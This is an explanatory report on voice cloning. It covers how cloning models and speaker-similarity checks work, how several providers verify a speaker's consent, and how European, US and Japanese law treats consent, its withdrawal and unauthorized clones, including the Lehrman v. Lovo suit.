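# Verifying and revoking consent in voice cloning

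## How a voice is cloned and what a consent check must establish

Voice cloning uses a computer to generate new speech that sounds like a particular person. A cloning model takes a recording of that person, called the reference recording, and a text, and produces audio of the voice speaking the text, whether or not the person ever said those words. Companies use the technique for dubbing, telephone assistants and accessibility tools. Criminals also use it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how a British energy company lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller with the cloned voice of its parent company's chief executive.

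Each clone involves four parties. The speaker is the person whose voice the model copies. The account holder is the customer who asks for the copy, and may be the speaker, an employer, a game studio or a stranger. The provider runs the service, and the listener hears the result. Listeners cannot easily protect themselves. In one set of experiments that Sun and colleagues cite, participants took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and judged correctly whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Protection therefore depends largely on whether the provider finds out that the speaker agreed. Legal definitions of consent vary, but any provider has to work out what evidence to collect and how often that evidence misleads.

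### From upload to output

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial Turkish speech system built by PatientDesk AI. For example, if a clinic wants appointment reminders in its receptionist's voice, the clinic, as account holder, uploads a recording and states that it has the receptionist's consent. The service stores this statement with the voice. Software converts the recording to a standard format and loudness and checks it for noise, echo and clipping. If the recording is long, the software keeps the cleanest 20 seconds.

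Later the clinic sends the text to be spoken. A normalizer rewrites figures and abbreviations as spoken words, so "750 TL'dir" becomes "yedi yüz elli liradır". The system then splits the result into chunks of at most 140 characters. The model uses the text, the reference audio and its output so far to predict the next 0.16 seconds of sound in a compressed numerical form. A decoder turns those numbers into a waveform, and the cycle repeats until the text ends. The first audio leaves the server about a tenth of a second after the request arrives.

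The model works the same way whether the recording comes from the receptionist or from a stranger's podcast, so a consent check exists only if the provider adds one. *Voice cloning*, a guide from the large commercial provider ElevenLabs, calls verification an ethical and legal safeguard, "not a technical requirement of the synthesis".

### Instant and fine-tuned clones

The clinic's clone is an instant clone. The model imitates a reference recording supplied at the moment of use, and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. A fine-tuned clone, which providers tend to sell as a "professional" voice, is made by training the model further on one speaker's recordings.

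Saygili and colleagues fine-tune the model with a low-rank adapter. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large weight matrix, W. Training keeps W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer multiplies by W + BA instead. At Alania-2's rank of 32, the adapter for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 65,536 numbers, compared with about a million in W. Training takes roughly two minutes on one graphics processor. One copy of the base model can serve many cloned voices, since each request specifies which adapter to use.

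Cloning a voice from a short sample takes seconds of speech. The open model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) needs three seconds. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice* sets a limit of ten seconds, and Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 60. OpenAI asks for a recording of 10 to 60 seconds with at least five seconds of actual speech. xAI's *Custom Voices* sets no minimum, though the company recommends 90 seconds or more. Fine-tuning takes longer recordings: one to five minutes for Alania-2, about 30 minutes for ElevenLabs, and 30 minutes to three hours for Microsoft's professional voice.

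*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested instant cloning with 18 open models. Likeness to the speaker rose steeply up to about 8 to 12 seconds of reference audio and then levelled off, although the stronger models kept improving. Alania-2 did best with 20 to 30 seconds, but with two minutes its speech had a character error rate of 90%. A voicemail greeting or a single social media clip can therefore be enough to clone a voice, so a speaker has no practical way to keep the necessary audio out of reach.

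The choice of method also determines where the voice is stored. A fine-tuned clone is stored as extra weights. An instant clone may be just the stored recording, which xAI lets customers download again. Google Cloud instead returns a "voice cloning key", a text string representing the voice, which the customer keeps.

### Why an instant clone works on unfamiliar speakers

Early multi-speaker systems kept a table with one row of numbers for each speaker in the training data, so they had no row for a new speaker. *Expressive Neural Voice Cloning* (2021) addresses this with a speaker encoder, a separate network that computes the row from a few audio samples. This row, called a speaker embedding, represents who is speaking and contains 256 numbers in that system. Training makes embeddings of the same person more similar and those of different people less similar. After training on enough voices,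 the encoder roughly captures how voices differ, and a new speaker's embedding falls within the range that the speech model already covers.

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018) found that cloned speech became significantly more natural and more like the target voice as the encoder was trained on more speakers; the largest single collection held 5,994. *Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-To-Speech with State-of-the-art Neural Speaker Embeddings* (2019) notes that clones were still less accurate for speakers outside the training data than for those in it, and often had the wrong accent. Training sets have since grown, and Qwen3-TTS was trained on over five million hours of speech in ten languages. It can clone a voice from an embedding, or from the reference audio and its transcript, which are placed before the new text as an example to continue.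 The second method preserves rhythm and intonation better.

ElevenLabs calls an instant clone "an educated guess" from prior knowledge. The guess is worse when the recording is unlike the training data. An early version of Alania-2, which was trained on Turkish speech, scored 0.41 for likeness when given an English reference recording, while a larger model with multilingual training scored 0.64.

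Cloning has also become easy to add to models that lack it. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) started with a video generator that offered no control over whose voice spoke. With one extra layer and a comparatively short round of training, the generator got higher likeness scores than five dedicated cloning systems. Providers that never planned to sell voice cloning may soon need consent checks as well.

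### Speaker similarity and thresholds

Those likeness scores come from comparing speaker embeddings, and a provider can use the same comparison to test whether two recordings belong to one person. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, each with n numbers:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

This is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, pictured as arrows: 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Every embedding network arranges voices differently, so a 0.6 from one network is not comparable to a 0.6 from another. The video-model experiments therefore scored each system with three networks.

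A check accepts a reading when its similarity to the reference recording reaches some threshold. In an invented example, five right speakers score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.41, and five wrong speakers score 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.06. The false rejection rate is the share of right speakers that the check rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong speakers that it accepts.

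| Threshold | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% (none of 5) | 40% (0.57 and 0.43 pass) |
| 0.50 | 20% (0.41 fails) | 20% (0.57 passes) |
| 0.60 | 40% (0.54 and 0.41 fail) | 0% (none of 5) |

No threshold eliminates both errors, because the two sets of scores overlap. Moving the threshold makes one error less common but the other more common. A better embedding network reduces the overlap.

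Real systems separate speakers far better than this. Saygili and colleagues compared recordings of 13 consenting speakers and chose a threshold of 0.45, at which they report a false rejection rate of 0.5% and a false acceptance rate of 0.45%. The false acceptance rate amounts to about 11 of 2,460 pairs of different speakers. The false rejection rate cannot come from simply counting failures, because there were only 84 same-speaker pairs and a single failure would already be 1.2%. Even if all 84 pairs had passed, the true false rejection rate could still be around 3.5%. Thirteen people are also too few to show how well the check works for relatives, children or unusual voices.

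The wrong speakers in that test were other people talking in their own voices, and clones are harder to reject. Alania-2's instant clones score about 0.65 on average against genuine recordings of the speaker, and its fine-tuned clones about 0.77. If the consent check uses the same embedding network, as seems likely, both averages are well above the 0.45 threshold, and a voice match alone would accept the clones. PatientDesk AI therefore also has the speaker read a random sentence live, but only for fine-tuned clones, because it reasons that they reproduce a voice closely. But instant clones also pass for the speaker at the company's threshold, which weakens that reasoning. For instant clones, the only barrier is the account holder's word. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge the gap and plan to extend live verification to them.

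### The four things to establish

A provider needs to know who is speaking as well as whether the voice matches. An embedding links one recording to another but not to a name, so the provider has to establish identity another way, such as through a verified account or an identity document. Otherwise, the provider has no one to ask when a dispute arises and may be unable to recognize a speaker who returns a year later to withdraw consent.

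Comparing the voice in the consent recording with the voice in the sample is meant to show that the person consenting is the person being cloned. Without this check, an account holder could read the consent statement in their own voice and upload a sample of someone else's. For this reason, OpenAI requires two recordings, one of the consent statement and one of the voice to be cloned, and rejects the request if the speakers differ.

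The speaker must also be present and willing. A recording of someone agreeing may be a replay or itself a clone, so some providers issue a consent challenge, a phrase the speaker must read aloud on the spot. ElevenLabs says its own check can show that the requester took part but cannot guarantee that the recording belongs to them. Willingness is even harder to establish from audio, since an actor who fears losing work may read the same sentence in the same tone as one who is glad to have it. Similarity scores do not measure willingness, but a provider can reduce the risk of reluctant consent by explaining the request to the speaker directly instead of leaving it to the account holder.

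Finally, the check must establish which uses the speaker agreed to, and for how long. Spoken consent often omits these terms. OpenAI's English script includes the words "I consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model", but no account holder, purpose or end date, and the system rejects any departure from the wording. Google Cloud also does not let customers use their own script. The recording would therefore have the same wording whether the speaker had agreed to one audiobook or to any use at all. The terms need to be kept in a separate consent record, which is stored evidence of who agreed, to what, when and until when.

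### What happens without consent

*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, by Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of the resulting harms. The researchers searched four incident databases by keyword, including that of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and found 734 candidate cases, of which they kept 569 after reading each one. They added 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports from 187 people in the United States, 96 of them voice actors, about incidents they had experienced or suspected.

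Two researchers independently coded a fifth of each collection, looking for any situation in which voice generation could lead to harm. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They then divided the rest between them. The coding produced 82 specific risks in 22 groups, under six headings: privacy and safety; authentication and espionage; individual rights and labor; information integrity; platform governance; and psychological and social harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the totals don't measure how common or severe each harm is. Half of the people who reported were voice actors, so complaints about work probably make up a larger share than they would in a sample of the public.

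The six pathways by which the harm arises are more useful for designing a check. One is direct impersonation. In Baltimore, police arrested a school athletic director who had allegedly cloned the principal's voice to fabricate racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal took no part in making the clone, so a service that required a live reading from him would have stopped it. In other cases, attackers posted voice actors' home addresses online in the actors' cloned voices. Three further pathways build on impersonation: platforms spread a fake before anyone verifies it, a clone defeats a bank's voice login, or a caller combines the voice with stolen personal details to sound more credible.

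A check on identity and presence does much less against the pathway that Sharma and colleagues call training data exploitation, in which someone collects a voice for one purpose and uses it for another. The actors Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the start-up Lovo, alleging that it obtained their voice samples for a limited project and then used them to create and sell synthetic voices. A voice match would have succeeded because the samples were genuine and the actors had supplied them willingly, but the dispute is over which uses they had agreed to. The Scottish actor Gayanne Potter makes a similar complaint about AI-generated announcements on ScotRail trains. Another performer reported that a game company had cloned her voice for retakes instead of hiring her again. The sixth pathway, consent erosion, is more gradual. Unauthorized fan projects with celebrity voices come to seem normal,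 and people begin to treat any public voice as free to use.

Even a thorough consent check protects speakers only from cloning on services that run it. Most of the incidents that Sharma and colleagues examined involved unidentified tools. Anyone can download Qwen3-TTS under a permissive license and run it on their own machine, where no provider can ask for consent.

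## What the law requires of consent and its withdrawal

Several kinds of law can apply to one cloned voice. Data protection law governs recordings of a person and the numbers that software computes from them. Publicity law governs the use of a recognizable voice, whatever technique produced it. Contract law enforces the parties' promises to each other. These laws differ most over withdrawal. In Europe a speaker can withdraw consent at any time, whereas a license under the leading American bill would run until its end date.

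### Consent under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a recording of a clinic's receptionist. A company needs a legal basis for using such information, and consent is one of six. Under Article 4, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear action. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Because consent must be specific, a receptionist who agrees to voice appointment reminders has not also agreed to voice advertisements. "Freely given" is the hardest condition for an employer to meet, because European regulators doubt that most employees can refuse a request from their boss without fear of the consequences.

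Article 7(3) lets a person withdraw consent at any time. Before obtaining consent, the company must tell the person about this right, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. A service that takes consent through a web page in half a minute would therefore struggle to justify accepting withdrawals only by post. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If the receptionist withdraws in March, the reminders sent in February remain lawful, but the clinic can no longer rely on her consent to generate new ones.

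Article 17 also requires a company to delete a person's data without undue delay once they withdraw consent, unless it has another legal ground for keeping the data. The duty has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for legal claims. Under the legal claims exception, a company could delete the voice data but keep the consent record in case the speaker later sues. The duty probably covers a fine-tuned clone as well as the recordings, since the clone's extra weights exist only to reproduce one identifiable person's voice.

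Withdrawal affects only processing that relies on consent. A studio might instead argue that it needs the voice to perform its contract with an actor, which is a separate legal basis under Article 6. Whether that argument works depends partly on whether the data are biometric.

### When a recording becomes biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A voice recording, like a photograph, does not usually meet this definition by itself. A speaker embedding can meet it, because software computes it from the voice and can use it to recognize the speaker.

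Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, with limited exceptions. These include explicit consent but not the performance of a contract, so a studio that needs an actor's consent under Article 9 cannot rely on the contract instead when the actor withdraws consent.

Whether Article 9 applies to a voice embedding depends on what the provider uses it for. A provider that compares embeddings to confirm that the consenting person is the speaker in the sample is identifying someone, so Article 9 applies. If it uses the same embedding only to generate speech, it can argue that it is not identifying anyone. The check that protects the speaker may therefore need a stricter form of consent than the clone does. A blocklist is even harder to fit within Article 9, because it may hold embeddings of people who have never dealt with the provider.

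Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lists a "voiceprint" among the identifiers it protects but does not define the word. A plain recording is probably not a voiceprint, but it is less clear whether an embedding made for synthesis is one. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that numerical "face signatures" fell outside the Act because they could not identify anyone. A speaker embedding generally can identify the speaker, which suggests that a cloning service should not count on the same defense.

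Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and obtain a written release. Since 2024 the release can be signed electronically, and the definition of an electronic signature includes an electronic sound. A spoken statement might therefore serve as the signature if the service attaches it to a written release. OpenAI's fixed script would not be enough alone, because it leaves out the purpose and how long the voiceprint will be kept or used.

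The Illinois Act has no equivalent of Article 7(3). The company must destroy the data once it has fulfilled the original purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. A speaker who withdraws consent could argue that the purpose has ended, but the Act does not settle whether it has. People can sue directly under the Act for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are higher.

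These differences between jurisdictions matter to providers because a cloning service is easy to offer everywhere. According to its May 2026 documentation, xAI offered custom voices only in the United States, excluding Illinois. The documentation gave no reason for either restriction.

### Rights over the voice itself

Privacy law does not much help a speaker who wants damages after a stranger publishes a clone of their voice. In the United States, the usual claim is the right of publicity, which the law firm Wiley Rein describes in *Is This Real?* (2026) as protection against unauthorized commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. This right is mostly state law, so its scope varies by state.

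Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is among the broadest laws protecting a person's voice. It gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their voice, and its definition of "voice" includes a simulation that listeners can readily identify as a particular person. A software supplier can also be liable if the software's primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice without authorization. A general cloning service would presumably argue that it falls outside this rule because most of its customers have permission. The right is freely assignable, so a singer could sign it away altogether, and the Act sets no maximum term for a license.

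A Japanese court first recognized a right to one's voice on September 30, 2026. KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the case. An anonymous TikTok account called "Nanami" had published more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal, with narration that sounded like the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda. Nanami is the surname of one of Tsuda's best-known characters. The account had more than 200,000 subscribers by November 2025, and viewers often remarked on the likeness. Tsuda demanded that TikTok close the account and that the videos come down.

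The defense argued that the voice was AI-generated and merely resembled Tsuda's, and that the videos had not harmed his reputation. The Tokyo District Court disagreed. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi said that a voice, like a portrait, symbolizes individual personality, and held that using Tsuda's voice without authorization and with an obvious intention to exploit its commercial appeal infringed his publicity rights. But the court dismissed his demand for deletion, because the account had already closed. Because the reasoning depends on commercial appeal, the ruling is a weaker precedent for a receptionist or a schoolteacher than for a star.

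### Consent to one use: *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Unlike Tsuda, who had not consented to anything, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had willingly sold recordings of themselves before they sued the start-up Lovo. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) decided which of their claims could go forward on the facts they alleged. A law professor's commentary, *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), goes through the ruling claim by claim.

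According to the complaint, Lovo approached both actors on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. A Lovo employee told Lehrman that the recordings were for internal, academic research only. He asked for a guarantee, and the employee replied that the scripts would "not be used for anything else". Lovo paid him $1,200. Sage was told she was reading test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear, and she received $400. The actors later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded identical to Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

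Under Fiverr's terms, a buyer of a voice-over received basic rights, which covered any purpose except commercials and similar broadcast spots. Commercial and broadcast rights cost extra, and Lovo had bought neither. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Oetken let the contract claim proceed because the messages and the terms supported the allegation that Lovo had gone beyond what the actors agreed to.

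The publicity claims under New York's civil rights law also survived. Lovo argued that because the state had passed a law in 2021 on digital replicas of dead people, the older statute must exclude replicas of the living. Oetken found no sign that the legislature had intended this. He also rejected the idea that using a made-up name protects a seller, because that would leave an enormous loophole. A consumer protection claim survived in part, because Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights that it may not have had. Oetken noted that subscribers could also be liable under New York law. Under the commentary's reading, they would be liable only for their own uses in advertising or trade. On either view, subscribers have reason to ask where a stock voice came from.

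Copyright helped the actors much less. Sage could sue over Lovo's use of her actual recording in investor pitches and marketing. But copyright in a sound recording covers only duplication of the recorded sounds, and a clone produces new ones, so the claims over the generated speech failed. Oetken also dismissed the claims over training because the complaint did not explain what training involved, but he let the actors amend it. The trademark and fraud claims failed too.

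No court has since decided whether the allegations are true. Lovo filed for Chapter 7, the American procedure for liquidating a business, on May 27, 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). The filing automatically halted the suit. Oetken stayed the case the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing on another motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788, so the actors may collect little even if they eventually win.

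The dispute suggests that a consent record should have separate terms for recording a voice, cloning it for internal testing, and selling the clone to customers.

### What the NO FAKES bill would require

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill, is the most detailed American attempt to define valid consent. The law firm Manatt, in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, counts it as the fourth version in about three years. Its sponsors introduced it on May 20, 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, as Raw Story reported in *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill's terms are not binding,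 but they show what legislators and their industry supporters think a proper license should contain.

The bill would give every person the right to authorize a "digital replica", meaning a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as that person's voice or likeness. A living person could license the right but, unlike in Tennessee, could not transfer it outright. Under the committee's amendment, nobody could lose the right through bankruptcy, a lien or a court order. This clause protects speakers from their own creditors, but it does not specify what happens to recordings and licenses held by a bankrupt provider such as Lovo.

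A license from an adult would be valid only if it is in writing, is signed by that adult and includes a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The version introduced in May also accepted an authorized representative's signature, but the committee removed that option for living adults, so an agent could no longer sign for an actor. A license would last at most ten years. It would be hard to argue that the "research purposes" Lovo allegedly gave describe a commercial voice product.

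The bill has no counterpart to the European right of withdrawal. An actor who regretted a nine-year license in its second year would have to rely on the contract to end it early. Even after a license ended, the bill would let anyone holding finished work keep using it within the license's terms. A publisher could keep selling an audiobook made with an authorized clone, but this provision would not allow it to generate a sequel. A system built for such a license has to treat stored output separately from the ability to produce more.

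Under the bill, an individual violator would owe at least $5,000 per work, and most companies at least $25,000. An online platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. A speaker could instead claim actual losses and the violator's profits if those were higher. Labeling a voice as AI-generated would not be a defense under the bill, though EU law separately requires providers to mark synthetic audio.

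### Contracts that limit or suspend consent

A contract can give speakers control that a statute does not. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice performers, won such terms in the video game contract that its members ratified in July 2025, after a strike of nearly eleven months. Employers must disclose how they intend to use a digital replica and obtain the performer's consent. During a strike, performers can also suspend their consent for employers to generate new material.

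If consent is suspended during a strike rather than withdrawn, the studio keeps the voice and the dialogue it has already generated, stops producing new lines, and may resume when the strike ends. A provider that can only delete a voice cannot carry out a suspension, because deletion is permanent. It needs a setting that pauses generation for every project under the contract.

The union's 2023 film and television contract, which ran until June 2026, required consent to be clear and conspicuous and to include a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Since January 2025, California has applied a similar rule beyond union members. A clause that lets a digital replica of someone do work they would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if it lacks such a description and they had no lawyer or union representing them. The rule is meant to protect workers like Lehrman and Sage,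 freelancers who negotiated by chat message.

The NO FAKES bill's ten-year limit and its requirements for a valid license would not apply where a collective agreement covers digital replicas. In those cases, a provider would have to check the agreement to know when consent ends.

### Minors and the dead

A voice match cannot show that a speaker is old enough to consent, and someone who has died cannot complete a consent challenge. For minors and people who have died, the provider has to verify another person's authority to consent, and laws differ on who holds that authority.

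| Law | Minors | The dead |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | For online services that rely on consent, a parent must agree if the child is under 16; countries may lower the age to 13 | Not covered; countries may make their own rules |
| ELVIS Act | Parent or guardian consents | Executors or heirs hold the right for 10 years, and longer while they keep using it commercially |
| NO FAKES bill | A court must approve the license, which lasts at most 5 years and ends at 18 | Heirs hold the right for 10 years, renewable in 5-year periods up to 70 years after death |

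The American bill is the strictest about children. A parent's agreement would need court approval, and authorization for a clone of a 16-year-old's voice would end on the speaker's eighteenth birthday. The provider would need the speaker's date of birth to enforce this, and would need a new signed license if the speaker wanted to continue.

After a person's death, heirs who wanted to renew would have to show that they had made authorized public use of the voice in the preceding two years. Under the committee's amendment, keeping an old recording on sale would be enough. This favors the estates of performers, since few other families sell recordings of their relatives. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract, a performer's consent continued after death unless the performer had limited it. If a performer had died without consenting, the producer had to ask an authorized representative, or the union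 if the producer could not find one.

### Who has to prove consent

A speaker who discovers a clone rarely knows who made it or what the maker's records contain. Save Our Voices Now, a British campaign, calls on the UK government to put the legal burden of proving consent on AI developers, to give every person ownership of their voice as intellectual property, and to let British courts enforce that right against any platform with UK users, wherever it is based.

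Part of the second demand is already law. Article 7(1) of the GDPR, which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, requires an organization that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. The duty falls on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. When a clinic uploads its receptionist's voice, the clinic may well be the controller and the cloning company only its contractor. A company may also rely on a legal basis other than consent, in which case it doesn't have to prove consent. The campaign's proposal would close both gaps by making the developer responsible in every case.

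By contrast, the NO FAKES bill would not make a general cloning service liable for what customers publish. A service would be liable only if it was designed primarily to replicate specific people without authorization, if it had little other commercial use, or if the company marketed it for that purpose. Outside the rules for online platforms, liability would also require actual knowledge or deliberate avoidance of it. The bill would not require providers to check for consent, though a provider could use a good consent check as evidence that its product has a legitimate purpose.

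Placing the burden on developers has a practical advantage, because only they can collect evidence at the moment of cloning. But they would have to keep identity documents and voice recordings for years, which creates a new store of sensitive data. And a developer who releases a model for anyone to download has no contact with the speaker, so a strict version of the rule could effectively ban open voice-cloning models.

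### The case against a broad voice right

Trendacosta (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in *Tell Congress* that the NO FAKES bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. But a platform that receives a complaint has to decide quickly whether an exemption applies, and it avoids liability if it removes the clip.

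To get the clip back, the person who posted it would need to sign a statement in front of a notary, give an address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform could then restore the clip, but only after at least 14 days, too late for a joke about the week's news. A complainant could also have a court clerk order the platform to identify the poster, a serious matter for an anonymous satirist. Anyone who filed a knowingly false complaint would owe at least $25,000, and a false complaint made without considering the exemptions in good faith would count as knowingly false. That should deter careless complaints from studios and record companies, though someone whose parody was removed would still have to go to court to collect.

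People who naturally sound alike present a harder problem. Oetken dismissed the trademark claims against Lovo partly because the actors' theory would threaten a newcomer who happened to sound like them. Since an unregistered trademark can be transferred, the theory might also have let a company buy the right to stop other people from sounding like Lehrman.

The NO FAKES bill covers only computer-generated replicas, so a human sound-alike could keep working but would face legal risk when licensing a clone of their voice. The bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance only if the complainant is not publicly recognized or has a voice without commercial value. An unknown actor who naturally sounds like a film star might therefore be unable to sell a voice clone safely, even with flawless proof of their own consent. In 2024, OpenAI said it would stop using one of ChatGPT's voices after Scarlett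 Johansson called it "eerily similar" to hers, according to KSL. A similarity score cannot settle such a dispute because it does not show whether the developer set out to copy anyone.

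## Checking consent when a voice is created

If a speaker later disputes a clone, the provider's best evidence will be what it collected at the time of the request. Some providers collect only a ticked box or a typed name, which shows that the account holder claimed to have permission. Others ask the speaker to read a fixed statement aloud, which shows that someone with the right voice has spoken those words at some time. The strictest providers ask the speaker to read a random phrase issued after the request, which shows that the speaker took part after that point. Both spoken methods depend on the reading being genuine and not a replay or a clone.

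### Ticked boxes and typed names

For instant clones, PatientDesk AI accepts the account holder's word on consent, and ElevenLabs seems to do the same in most cases. ElevenLabs' customer guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, tells users to upload or record audio, name the voice, confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone it, and save. Nobody has to read a separate statement aloud, so the system has no second recording to compare with the sample.

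Other ElevenLabs pages differ on whether more is required. In its general guide to cloning, ElevenLabs states that both instant and fine-tuned clones include a reading test, which it calls a voice captcha. ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, a sales page, mentions the captcha only for fine-tuned clones. ElevenLabs' *Create IVC voice* covers the company's API, which customers' own software uses to send requests, and lists only a name and audio files as requirements for an instant clone. The API's reply indicates whether the new voice needs verification, and a match with certain protected voices triggers that requirement. ElevenLabs probably accepts the account holder's word for most instant clones and reserves the captcha for voices its software flags.

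*Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, from the text-to-speech company Speechify, describes the company's old consent process, in which the customer's software sent the speaker's full name and email address along with the voice sample. Speechify created the voice in response to that single request, so the speaker had no chance to object first. A fraudster could type the victim's real name and email address, and the record would look just like an honest one. The record still had some value, because it gave Speechify someone to contact in a dispute, and a false entry would count against the account holder.

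Asking a user to read a script aloud verifies consent no better than a ticked box if the provider does not check the recording. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for US attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, describes tests of Speechify's consumer products, which are separate from its API. The software displayed a script but accepted a recording of any words, or an uploaded file. The user then ticked one box to declare a right to the recording. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used it to generate the message of a fake robocall from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. A complaint is written to persuade, but any customer could repeat these tests. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* had already found basic safeguards missing at four of six companies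 in 2025.

### A fixed spoken statement

OpenAI clones voices from recordings only for eligible customers, who must first contact its sales team. Its consent script comes in 16 languages. OpenAI's *Create voice consent* specifies that the customer uploads a recording of the speaker reading the script, along with a language code and a label of the customer's choosing. OpenAI stores the recording and returns an ID. The customer then sends the ID with the voice sample, and OpenAI checks the wording and the voice.

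OpenAI allows one consent recording to be used for several voices, for actors who make more than one attempt. This is reasonable because small differences between samples can change how the clone sounds. But the same recording would presumably also pass the check if the account holder made another voice months later from an old interview with the actor, who might never hear about it. An organization can have up to 20 voices made from recordings.

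Google Cloud uses the same English consent statement as OpenAI, with its own name in place of OpenAI's. The customer records the statement and the voice sample, preferably in the same surroundings, and sends both in one request. Google Cloud's instructions do not mention comparing the voices in the two recordings. Later requests for speech need only the voice cloning key, which also works on several devices at once.

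Neither script names the account holder, so if an actor records OpenAI's script for one studio, any other studio could submit the same recording, and a voice match would not detect the reuse. The script's wording is public and does not change, so the recording would keep matching it.

Microsoft closes part of this gap in its personal voice service. The speaker records a statement giving their first and last name and saying they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used by" a company they name. The customer enters the speaker's and company's names separately, and both must match the recording. Microsoft also uses the statement to check that the speaker is the person in the voice sample. The consent record contains the two names, the language, the project and the dates. The customer cannot change either name afterwards.

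If a clinic's receptionist records this statement, the recording names the clinic, so another business could not easily pass it off as permission given to it. The receptionist also says her name in her own voice, which is better evidence than a name typed by her employer. But the statement includes no purpose or end date, and its wording is weak because she says only that she is aware of the plan, not that she agrees to it. Microsoft treats this as explicit consent, but a speaker who later regretted the recording could argue that she knew about the plan without agreeing to it.

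Microsoft lets customers record the statement live in its portal or upload a file made earlier. An uploaded file can show that the speaker once said the required statement for the right company, but not that they still consent.

The voice comparison is one of the less expensive parts of such a scheme. In *Our Commitment to Consent*, Ahmed (2024) says that his company, Resemble AI, built a tool that matches the person who consents to the voice in the data, and released it as open-source software. Providers can therefore hardly cite a lack of technology as a reason for skipping the comparison.

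### A random phrase read on the spot

Speechify's current process takes two requests. In the first, the customer's software sends the speaker's full name and asks for a consent challenge. Speechify returns a phrase and an ID, which are valid once, for one customer and for a short time. The speaker then records the phrase aloud, and Speechify says this recording must last 5 to 30 seconds. In the second request, the software sends the recording, the ID and a voice sample of 10 to 30 seconds. Speechify transcribes the recording, then compares the words with the phrase it issued and the voice with the sample. If both match, it creates the voice.

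If a check fails, the software receives one of these error codes:

| Code | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| `consent_phrase_mismatch` | The speaker misread the phrase | Read again |
| `consent_speaker_mismatch` | The reading and the sample are in different voices | The person being cloned must do the reading |
| `consent_recording_unusable` | Silence, too little speech or an unreadable file | Record again |
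| `consent_verification_required` | The request used the old name and email | Use a consent challenge |

According to Speechify's *Voice Cloning API*, a failed attempt uses up the challenge, so every retry needs a new phrase. This prevents a fraudster from improving a reading of one phrase over many attempts. The separate codes help honest customers correct a bad recording, but a fraudster can also learn from them whether the words or the voice caused the failure.

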